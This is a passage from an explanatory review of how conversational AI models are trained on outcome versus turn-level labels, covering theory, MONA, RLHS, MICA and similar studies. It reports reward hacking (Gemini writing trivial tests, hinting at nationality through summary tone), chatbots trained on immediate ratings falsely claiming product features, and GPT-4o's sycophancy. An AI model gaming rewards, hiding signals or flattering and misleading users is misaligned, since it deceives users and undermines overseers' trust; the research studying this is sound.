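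The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered. $C$ measures coverage. If the new model takes some step in some situation ten times as often as the model that produced the data, $C$ is at least 10, and the same guarantee requires at least ten times as much data.

The bound on the error grows with the solution length $H$ to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data $n$. To keep the bound the same for longer solutions, $n$ must grow as $H^3$. Going from 5 steps to 20, with everything else fixed, takes $(20/5)^3 = 64$ times the data. If the requirement doubled with every extra step, it would take 32,768 times the data. This polynomial growth is what "up to polynomial factors" means in the claim that outcome labels are no harder to learn from. The bound is an upper limit, so the real requirement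 may be smaller.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms, not the labels. They extend the result to choices between two whole sequences, which would include whole conversations. But a factor of 64 is easier to tolerate in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, than in conversation, where each outcome may need a real user.

The coverage condition is also hard to meet for language. Suppose the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps. It is then about a million times as likely ($2^{20}$) to produce the whole sequence. $C$ can still be as low as 2 in a maze, where many routes lead to the same square. But the situation at turn 20 of a conversation includes everything said before, so different conversations almost never lead to the same situation, and $C$ is also about a million.

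One way out is to treat histories with the same meaning as the same situation. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, does this and runs into a different obstacle. Suppose an early step is either sound or faulty. Each later step blurs the difference, because both kinds of beginning can lead to the same place. Let $\Delta^2$ be the size of the difference right after step $t$, and $\eta$ the largest share of it that can survive one more step. Telling the two cases apart from outcomes alone, with a total error rate of at most $\epsilon$, then takes at least

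$$n \geq \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes. With a fixed amount of data, this sets a limit on how far back from the outcome a step can be and still be judged, which Emadi calls the critical horizon:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps when $\eta$ is 0.9 and 32 when $\eta$ is 0.7. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and about two in the second.

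| Change in length | Growth in data under Jia's bound | Growth under Emadi's bound, $\eta = 0.9$ | Growth under Emadi's bound, $\eta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 steps | 64 times | 5 times | 211 times |
| 20 to 80 steps | 64 times | 556 times | About 2 billion times |

The columns for Emadi's bound show the growth in data needed to judge the first step. The two results are compatible because Jia's bound is an upper limit that holds $C$ fixed, while Emadi's is a lower limit for a setting in which $C$ grows exponentially with length. For short sequences, the exponential growth may not matter much.

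Steps beyond the horizon need intermediate checks. The signal starts fading again after each check, so if it fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checks work best. For example, a 50-step process with $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 outcomes has a horizon of about 47 steps, so it needs at least one check. Running many continuations from the same step helps only a little, because their results are correlated, as the errors of Kohli's nine AI judges were.

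These checks are less necessary, though, if sound and faulty first steps lead to almost the same outcomes, because someone who cares only about outcomes then loses little by confusing them. The checks matter more when people care about the reasoning itself, or when the model improves so much that an early mistake becomes the main reason it fails.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

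Some researchers prefer process supervision for safety reasons, even where outcome labels would work as well. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by an organisation working on AI tools for research, gives two arguments. First, some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, have no outcome to train on yet. Second, a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise it without doing what people wanted, for example by tampering with how it is measured.

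Uesato and colleagues apply the second argument to assistants. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction could gradually steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, her later satisfaction doesn't add to the reward for steering her earlier, so training gives the assistant no incentive to do it.

However, process supervision requires people to understand what a good step looks like. A developer can reward a computer-chip layout for using less power without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Ought concedes that training on the final result will almost always do better on any single measure, and that this approach has repeatedly been more successful in the history of machine learning. In mathematics, Lightman and colleagues found instead that process supervision, supposedly the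 safer method, also performed better, but they don't know whether this holds in other fields.

Step labels alone also don't remove the incentive to game the result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It received one reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards together, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass.

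Their alternative, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step only on its own reward:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, which is close to an advantage. The model no longer gained from making its tests easy. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary model, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

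In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, but under MONA it didn't. These are deliberately simple two-step tasks, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

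Turn-level RLHF already resembles MONA, since it usually ignores later turns. But MONA conflicts with letting annotators see where a reply leads. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model went on to make, and the hints about nationality came back. Showing annotators how a conversation continued could likewise reward replies that produce good-looking results by means the annotators wouldn't approve of.

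MONA also depends on the overseer's foresight, and it rules out brilliant plans along with harmful ones if people can't see why they would work. It doesn't help when a single reply can win undeserved approval, as with flattery. In January 2025, the researchers proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

### Can people check a turn for correctness?

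The results from mathematics depend on assumptions that conversation may not meet, most obviously that each step is right or wrong. A rater can check a timetable to see whether the island boat sails every day, but has no comparable way to check whether the assistant proposed the right island. People agree less when they have to judge how good a reply is.

Everyday instructions lie somewhere between a proof and a conversation. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea of a first wrong step from mathematics, but found that step difficult to locate automatically in instructions that a computer can't carry out. Their judges decide only whether a set of instructions contains any failure serious enough to keep someone from reaching the goal.

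Labelling steps is also hard when the mistake is a missing step, as in one of their examples. A model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days during which the other owners could buy it. None of the steps it wrote is clearly the one to mark as wrong. Similarly, a conversation in which the assistant never asks about the budget may have no single bad turn.

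It also makes less sense to stop labeling at the first mistake in a conversation. A wrong line usually invalidates the rest of a proof, but an assistant that gets a ferry time wrong can correct it a turn later, and the user may lose nothing. Labels that end at the first mistake would leave out the correction, which developers want to encourage.

### Do the rewards of turns add up?

Jia's theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for the steps, but a proof is correct only if every step is correct. Emadi gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but the whole process is correct only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). Training a model to raise the sum could favor long solutions that are nearly right.

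Conversations mix the two patterns. Small delays roughly add up, but the eight cups of salt ruined the cake no matter how good the other nine replies were. A correction follows neither pattern, because it is useful only if there was an earlier mistake.

Formally, we can always make the rewards add up by giving the last turn the value of the whole conversation and every other turn zero. But the last reward then depends on everything said earlier. This makes the set of possible reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ enormous, and $C$ grows too because histories with the same ending can no longer count as the same situation. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is much weaker.

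### Is the goal fixed from the start?

The answer to a mathematics problem is fixed before the model writes its first step, but users often discover what they want as they go. Suppose the woman's father decides after the second turn that he will fly after all. Proposing an island reachable by train and ferry was right at the time, but it might count as wasted time under an outcome label based on the final trip. An annotator labeling the turn can judge the proposal by what the user wanted then, provided the annotator doesn't know about the father's change of mind or can set it aside.

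A developer could try to include the user's current goal in the description of the situation, as both theories would require. But the goal is partly in the user's head, and the transcript may show only hints of it, whereas someone marking a proof can see the whole problem.

The assistant can also change the goal. If it persuades the woman to prefer staying on the mainland, the trip becomes easier to plan and she may be satisfied at the end. An outcome label would reward this. Judging each turn separately removes that reward, but only if the annotator notices the persuasion and doesn't mistake it for good advice.

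## Which labels train better conversational models?

In recent experiments, the most successful training methods combined a signal for the whole conversation with a signal for each turn. But the turn signals came from AI judges, simulated users and hand-written rules, and hardly ever from people. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to use accurate turn labels than about whether human labels are accurate enough.

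### How credit reaches a turn

When training uses only turn labels, each reply's credit is its own score. Training maximises the expected score of each reply separately and makes replies with negative credit less likely.

When each conversation has one label, training maximises the expected label, but the algorithm must still assign credit to individual turns. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm, does this in the simplest way, by giving every turn in a conversation the same credit. The model holds a group of conversations from the same starting point, and the credit for each turn is its conversation's label minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

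A mixture adds the two kinds of credit together. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use the formula

$$A_t = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma} + w\,(r_t - \bar r)$$

where $R$ is the conversation's result, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, $r_t$ is the score of turn $t$, $\bar r$ is the average turn score in that conversation, and $w$ is a weight.

Suppose a man wants to return a leaking kettle. An assistant practises this conversation four times, giving three replies each time, and the man gets his refund in two of the four conversations. Good replies score +1, bad ones score −1, and $w$ is 1.

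| Conversation | Refund | Turn labels | Credit from the outcome only | Credit from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the second reply says, wrongly, that he must pay the postage | Yes | +1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | +1.67, −0.33, +1.67 |
| B: all three replies are good | Yes | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| C: the second reply gives a wrong address and the third repeats it | No | +1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | +0.33, −1.67, −1.67 |
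| D: all three replies are good, but he never posts the kettle | No | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |

The outcome-only method rewards the false statement about postage because it occurred in a successful conversation. It also punishes three good replies in conversation D. More data will fix the second problem, because good replies lead to refunds more often than bad ones and so will earn more credit on average. But if the false statement never prevents a refund, outcome-only training will never discourage it, however many conversations the developer collects. Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can work out the value of steps from total scores, but their theorem covers only what the total includes.

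Annotators who label individual turns catch the false statement immediately. They would also reward every reply in conversation D, so training would not encourage the assistant to look for a reply that gets more people to post their kettles, unless the annotators thought of that themselves.

The mixture discourages the false statement but still penalizes conversation D, because the turn scores only redistribute credit within a conversation and D has none to redistribute. Zhu and colleagues designed it this way so that the turn scores couldn't change which conversations counted as successes.

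### Choosing between whole conversations

Lang and colleagues compared whole-conversation labels with turn labels. In their main task, a teacher explains a topic to a student who likes to learn in a particular way, for example through discussion. Language models played both parts. Another model, Gemini Ultra, chose the better of two finished lessons according to a written description of good teaching. No people gave preferences or judged the results.

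The researchers' algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), trains the teacher against itself. The current teacher gives two lessons from the same starting point, and a preference model trained on Gemini's choices estimates the probability that one is better than the other. A further model estimates, at each turn, how likely the finished lesson is to win. Leaving out a penalty for straying too far from the original model, the value of reply $y$ after the conversation so far $x$ is

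$$Q(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{finished lesson} \succ \text{another lesson by the same teacher}) \mid x, y\right]$$

If the teacher's chance of winning is 50% before a reply and 60% after it, the reply gets a credit of 0.1. The other lesson starts from the beginning, so a reply has to do well against every way the teacher might have run the lesson, including those that never reach the same point. Lang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm converges to a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, again allowing for the penalty.

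They also trained teachers on turn labels, for which an AI judge compared two replies to the same conversation and considered their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. The cleanest comparison is between two teachers trained by RLHF, one on whole-lesson labels and one on turn labels. Gemini preferred the whole-lesson teacher's lessons 55% of the time when the models had 770 million parameters, and 82% of the time when they had 3 billion. It preferred a teacher trained with a variant of MTPO to the turn-label teacher even more often (72% and 95%), so the algorithm mattered as well as the labels.

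The difficulty of predicting where a reply leads does not seem to explain the turn labels' poor results. Lang and colleagues also tried turn labels based on playing both replies out to the end of the lesson and comparing the results. In a comparison judged by a smaller model, the teacher trained on these labels won 48.5% of the time against the one trained on predictions, so playing the lesson out made no visible difference. Whole-lesson RLHF beat both, winning 59% and 60% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that turn labels do worse because they go out of date as the teacher changes during training, and because they compare only replies within one conversation, not different ways of running the lesson.

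The test favoured whole-lesson labels, because Gemini supplied them and then judged the finished teachers in the same way, by comparing whole lessons. The models were also small, even for 2024.

In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, and simple choices between conversations were nearly as useful for training as the prices themselves. Training on the prices gave an average reward of 58.4, and training only on which of two conversations ended in a better sale gave 57.1. MTPO reached 58.6 when the researchers first collected a fixed set of such choices and fitted a preference model to it.

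### Splitting one rating between the turns

Many developers have only one rating per conversation, often from the user. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) divide such a rating into a score for each turn. They used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. After each conversation, the speakers rated how positive or negative they had felt.

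Like Jia and colleagues, they look for turn scores that add up to the conversation's overall rating. A three-turn conversation rated 60 could have turn scores of 20, 20 and 20, or 60, 0 and 0. Comparing many conversations should narrow down the possible scores, but the fitted model gave nearly every turn the same score.

Lee and colleagues therefore added the listener's facial expression. A program labelled the listener's face as positive ($f_t = 1$) or not ($f_t = 0$), and the researchers fitted turn scores $r_t$ that make the following as small as possible:

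$$\lambda\Big(R - \sum_{t} r_t\Big)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(f_t - r_t)^2$$

Here $R$ is the rating, $T$ is the number of turns, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rating counts compared with the faces. The finished reward model, GELI, takes only text as input, so it can score replies without video. The researchers used it to train Llama 2 and had 300 crowd workers judge the replies. For some of the criteria, the table gives the percentage of replies that met each one.

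| Criterion | Untrained Llama 2 | Rating only | Faces only | Rating and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26.7 | 16.3 | 25.3 | 44.3 |
| Emotional connection | 30.7 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 39.7 |
| Would use again | 28.0 | 11.3 | 26.0 | 41.7 |
| Specific | 77.3 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 80.3 |
| Sensible | 80.3 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 80.7 |

The combined version did best on six of the eight criteria. Splitting the rating without the faces made the model worse than untrained Llama 2 on all eight. A single rating therefore helped only when something else indicated which turns had gone well. The researchers trained each version once, so some of the differences could be luck.

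The crowd workers also judged single replies to an excerpt, so the study doesn't show that whole conversations improved. They called the human speakers' replies positive only 16% of the time, less often than untrained Llama 2's. The human replies were transcribed speech, full of "uh huh" and "yeah", which can sound warm on a video call but convey little in writing.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to divide a conversation's final rating among one speaker's turns, so that the turn scores add up to the rating. One version received only the transcript and the final rating, while a second also received written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze, nods and facial expressions. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other had finished college. The first version scored this friendly-looking question as neutral or slightly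 positive, while the second scored it as clearly negative. If the listener really was uncomfortable, an annotator reading only the transcript would probably have missed it too.

Human judges again compared replies from models trained on these scores. The new versions did best on six of nine criteria, but the original GELI led on emotional connection, positivity and willingness to use the model again. It led by at most two points, which is small compared with the variation between samples. The main advantage of the new method is that nobody has to design a formula for each kind of reaction.

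On a separate set of emotional-support conversations, the version that used listeners' reactions raised the share of replies that judges wanted to use again from 17% to 40%, but the share they found sensible fell from 92% to 77%. Ratings of how people felt reward warmth, and training on them can evidently make replies worse in other ways.

### The same scores, used three ways

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of all three designs. Its assistant comforts a simulated user, and an AI judge tracks how far the user is from having their emotional needs met. Each turn's reward is the amount by which it reduces that distance. If the distance goes from 10 to 7, up to 8, and then down to 3, the three rewards are 3, −1 and 5.

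These rewards add up to 7, the starting distance minus the final distance. A method that uses only the total is therefore training on the outcome, even though the total is a sum of turn scores. All the methods received the same kind of turn score, so differences in the results come from how they used it.

MICA gives each reply two kinds of credit. One is based on its immediate reward, compared with that of all other turns in the group of sampled conversations. The other is based on the total reward from that turn onwards, compared with the total from the same turn number in the other conversations. In the example, the second reply has an immediate reward of −1 but a total of 4 from that turn onwards, ignoring a small discount for later turns. The reply might have been a painful question that made the progress at turn 3 possible.

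| Model | Before training | Total only (GRPO) | Immediate turn rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

These scores are averages of three runs on EMPA, a test of emotional support with simulated users and a different AI judge. For every model, keeping the turn rewards separate scored higher than adding them up, and the mixture scored higher still. The gaps are several times the variation between runs.

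This result seems to contradict Lang and colleagues, who found that turn labels did worse than whole-conversation labels. But Lang's whole-conversation methods estimated how each turn changed the chance of success, while GRPO gives every turn the same credit. The turn labels also differed, since MICA's turn rewards measured progress during the conversation and Lang's compared two possible replies. Which labels do better depends on whether the training method can trace the result back to particular turns, and whether the turn labels measure something that leads to the result.

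The best weighting of the two signals is less certain. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on future reward from 0 to 1, with the rest going to immediate reward, and found that 0.5 to 0.7 worked best. They call the weight on future reward the turn-level weight because it applies to the comparison between replies at the same turn number. Qwen2.5-7B passed an average of 9.0 of EMPA's 30 cases at a weight of 0.5, compared with 8.0 at 0 and 8.4 at 1.

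With five trials per setting, differences of one case or less could be chance. In another of the paper's tests, the two extreme settings passed only 6.0 and 6.7 cases with the same model, so results for a single setting varied more between tests than the settings differed from each other. The weight had a clearer effect on length, with the average conversation growing from 27 turns to 32 as the weight rose from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues see this as more sustained support, which is plausible for someone in distress, but a longer conversation would be a poor result for the man with the kettle.

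### Simulated feelings and simulated sales

Zhu and colleagues' mixture also had a large effect in *EIBench*, where a model plays a user and, after every reply, updates numbers for how upset the user is and how well the user and assistant get on. Some of the 2,222 scenarios call for comfort or building rapport, while others require the assistant to repair its own mistake or calmly refuse an unreasonable demand. A score of 0 means the user ends as they began, and 100 means the conversation reached a realistic good result.

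Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training, −4.9 after training on the final result alone, and +22.4 after training on the mixture of the final result and turn scores. The mixture subtracts each conversation's average from its turn scores. Without that subtraction, the model reached only +10.0, partly because the turn scores then act as a second reward for the whole conversation and interfere with the reward for the final result.

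The trained model's score also rose from −23.7 to +16.6 with a simulator it had not trained on, and it improved on two outside tests, so its gains weren't limited to the simulator used in training. However, AI systems judged all of these results.

In more than 4,000 comparisons, people talked to two of 15 existing models and chose the one that handled the situation better. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the training simulator's, excluding the simulator's own model, but much of that agreement is about which models are weak. Among the eight other models that the simulator ranked highest, the published ranks have a correlation of only about 0.2. Some drop is inevitable when models are close in quality, but a simulator that doesn't predict which good models people prefer is of doubtful use for improving a model that is already good.

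Turn rewards can also come from simple rules. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained a sales agent on simulated customers. A reply lost points if it repeated earlier turns or copied the standard sales script. Otherwise, it earned the most when it was about 30 tokens long. At the end of the conversation, an AI judge decided whether the customer intended to buy, and the agent lost points for breaking regulations.

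The final reward and the turn reward are on very different scales. If the final reward varies ten times as much, and a method adds the two before dividing by the standard deviation of the sum, the turn reward contributes only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers therefore standardise each reward separately, then add the results with equal weights.

Their agent made a sale in 24.4% of conversations, compared with 22.9% for GRPO and 22.2% before reinforcement learning. An agent trained only on single-turn situations made a sale in 21.6%, slightly worse than with no reinforcement learning, and became very repetitive. This supports training on whole conversations. The evidence for separate standardisation is weaker. The agent still made a sale in 24.1% of conversations without it, although its score for following regulations fell from 66.7 to 64.1.

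Simulated sales rates closely matched real ones across 50 combinations of product and customer type, with a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the simulator reflects how hard each sale is, but it does not show that the simulator can predict which of two agents would sell more to real customers.

### Starting again from a milestone

None of these methods solves the problem that replies in different conversations have different histories. Trying several replies from the same point in a conversation would give them the same history, but doing this at every turn quickly produces too many conversations. Four replies at each of 15 turns would produce more than a billion.

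Alibaba's technical report *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a practical compromise for a voice assistant that uses tools, such as a flight-booking system. The developers define milestones, which are important steps in a task. When a practice conversation reaches a milestone, they save the conversation and the database, then sample several continuations from there. For example, if the milestone is finding the right flight, the continuations show whether the assistant does better to confirm the fare next or reserve the seat immediately.

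Rewards come at three levels:

| Level | What the developers compare | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Several complete conversations | Whether the task ended correctly, without forbidden changes or broken rules |
| Milestone | Several continuations from one saved point | How each continuation ends |
| Turn | Replies or actions at one chosen point | Choice of tool, correct details, unauthorised changes and quality of the reply |

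If the airline's rules forbid a change, the assistant succeeds by refusing, explaining why, and leaving the booking alone. It must also ask for confirmation before it changes a booking, so a conversation like A, which reached the right booking by luck, could still fail.

The new assistant completed 82.0% of tasks in a speech-based test, up from 78.4% for the previous version. The versions differed in other ways too, so the three levels of reward may not have caused the gain. The method also needs tasks that a program can check, such as booking a flight, so it doesn't suit conversations with no definite point of success, such as one with a grieving user who wants to be understood.

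### Would human turn labels work as well?

| Source | Where the turn signal came from | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | AI judge, for the turn-label comparison | AI judges |
| Lee and colleagues | A fitted split of people's ratings, plus a program's reading of listeners' faces | People |
| *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* | AI judge dividing people's ratings, in one version with listeners' reactions | People |
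| Zhang and colleagues | AI judge | AI judge |
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulator | Simulators and AI judges (people ranked only existing models) |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules | AI judge |
| *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* | Program checks and other automatic scoring | Mostly automatic tests |

Human annotators did not label turns for training in any of these studies. COLLABLLM took its training signal from simulated conversations, although real users judged the finished assistant.

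Human turn labels can conflict with a conversation's outcome more than most of these signals can. In *MICA* and *EIBench*, the final result is essentially the starting point plus the changes at each turn, so the turn signal can't conflict much with the outcome. But human labels for the Alexa conversations studied by Ghazarian and colleagues had little relation to the users' own ratings. Adding labels like those to a user's rating would change what the assistant learns to do, as well as indicating which turns mattered.

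Subtracting each conversation's average, as Zhu and colleagues do, would remove some human errors. If one annotator labels a whole conversation, her strictness lowers every score equally and cancels out. Random mistakes do limited harm. If annotators mislabel a quarter of turns at random, the average gap between good and bad turns falls from 2 points to 1, but good turns still score higher on average. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that three AI judges that used quite different scales, but mostly agreed on the direction of change, produced almost equally good assistants.

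A bias that raters share, such as a preference for long replies, would remain and shift credit towards the longest replies in both successful and failed conversations. The outcome label would correct this only if padding made people less likely to achieve their goals.

Having people label every turn would also take a lot of time. Training one of the smaller models in *MICA* took 727 scenarios, each used twice, with four conversations of up to 15 turns each time, or up to about 87,000 replies. At a minute per reply, people would need about 1,450 hours to label them, and they would have to do it during training, because the model generates new conversations as it changes. A developer would more likely train a reward model on a smaller set of human labels, and the reward model would add its own mistakes to the annotators'.

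None of these studies held labelling time fixed and varied only the kind of label, so they can't show which kind is most useful per hour. The timings by Finch and colleagues suggest that much of the work is reading, so an annotator who has just read a conversation can probably mark its bad turns and rate the whole in little more time than either task would take alone. It would be wise to ask for the turn marks first, so that a good ending doesn't lead her to overlook the false claim about postage.

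## Does approval in the moment match what users want?

Approval in the moment is a reasonable guide to what users want when they can see whether a reply is good, but a poor one when the reply also changes how they judge it. In recent studies, people gave high ratings to false shopping advice and flattering personal advice.

"What users want" has at least four meanings, which can conflict within a single conversation. Suppose a man's mother left him her piano, but his brother still has it. The man asks an assistant for help. It tells him he is completely in the right and drafts an angry letter. After six rounds of changes, he sends it.

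| Meaning | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval now | Does he like the reply as he reads it? | Yes, he gives "completely in the right" a thumbs-up |
| Satisfaction at the end | How does he rate the finished conversation? | 3 out of 5, because the letter took so long |
| Success at the task | Did he get the piano? | Yes, within a week |
| Endorsement on reflection | Looking back, is he glad he took the advice? | No, because his brother hasn't spoken to him for a year |

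*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shallow preferences, which apply only in particular instances, from values, the deeper principles that guide someone across situations. For example, a man might prefer to win an argument with his brother even though he values their relationship.

What the man endorses on reflection is probably closest to his real interests, but it is also the hardest to measure. His judgment depends on when someone asks him, since a week after the piano arrived he would have called the letter a triumph. It also depends on what he knows. If his brother had already booked a van to deliver the piano and never told him, he may still believe the letter was necessary.

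For many requests the four meanings agree. Someone who asks for a limerick about a goat wants to laugh now, and later events won't change whether it was funny.

### When advice affects its own rating

People who rate advice before acting on it have to forecast how it will turn out. Marklund and Van Roy's formula for choice includes this forecast in the score. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assistant can raise the forecast by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic, and training on immediate ratings rewards both.

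Their remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of affairs, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs, and $U(s)$ is how well things will go for the customer in that case. The customer's belief after the conversation is $b$, and $P$ is a separate simulator's estimate. The assistant's words can change $b$ but not $P$, as long as the simulator never reads the conversation. Mistakes in the simulator therefore make the feedback less accurate without giving the assistant a reason to mislead anyone.

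The length of hindsight also matters. A week would have been too short for the man with the piano. Liang and colleagues calculate how wrong the comparison between two conversations can be after $N$ steps of hindsight. If each future step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the rewards at each step span a range of 1, the error is at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

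They tested the idea on a shopping chatbot. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and otherwise wants to pay as little as possible. The shop has three products that look suitable. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer has to ask about them.

Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a product with the feature, the score is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. If the required feature is 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77. The researchers call this score true utility.

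The training used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, in place of people. The model played customers who visited two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop had served them better. In one version, the customers made this judgment straight away, and in the other they first found out more about what they had bought.

Chatbots trained on immediate choices learned to claim features that the products didn't have. With one training algorithm, Llama 2 7B reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, so its customers would have done much better to leave the shop. Training with hindsight gave a utility of 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, less accurately, utility was still 0.12. This fits the argument that the simulator doesn't have to be very good.

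### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

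| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings don't distinguish the chatbots. With 100 people using each, the gap of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error. Learning the outcome lowered the first chatbot's average rating by more than a point and left the second's almost unchanged.

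Users' first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight were correlated with true utility, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings can therefore be informative, but they seem to stop being so once a model has learned to raise them by making false claims. Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

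The setting was artificial. The models were small, participants read replies prepared in advance, and nobody spent their own money or chose their own requirement. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, so one very misleading reply could have affected the results for everyone who saw it.

The simulated judges are another weak point. In a separate check, the AI judge preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in eighteen.

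The study also doesn't show that judging turns is worse than judging conversations. Participants gave their first ratings after the whole interaction, once they had decided what to buy. Conversation-level labels can therefore fail in the same way as turn-level labels, because the rater may still believe a false claim.

An annotator with the product list could have caught the false claim in the turn where it appeared, and one with a timetable could have caught the mistake about the Sunday boat. In both cases, the judge lacked information that already existed. Hindsight is more valuable when nobody has the information yet, as when the man sends his letter.

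### Thumbs and hearts

Commercial developers have trained assistants on users' approval, with results similar to those of the shopping experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI published no test of each change on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

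OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with a small number of users went well. Those trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If the training rewarded whatever people approve of in the moment, the model was bound to do well on a test of that approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

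In a more controlled experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 70B on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% in a live trial, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

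This habit makes sense because people often use the heart to end a conversation warmly. A heart on the last reply may be a comment on the whole conversation or just a goodbye, but the reward model credits it to that reply.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. That shows some connection with lasting satisfaction. But people also return to things they wish they used less, so coming back is weak evidence that the chatbot did them good.

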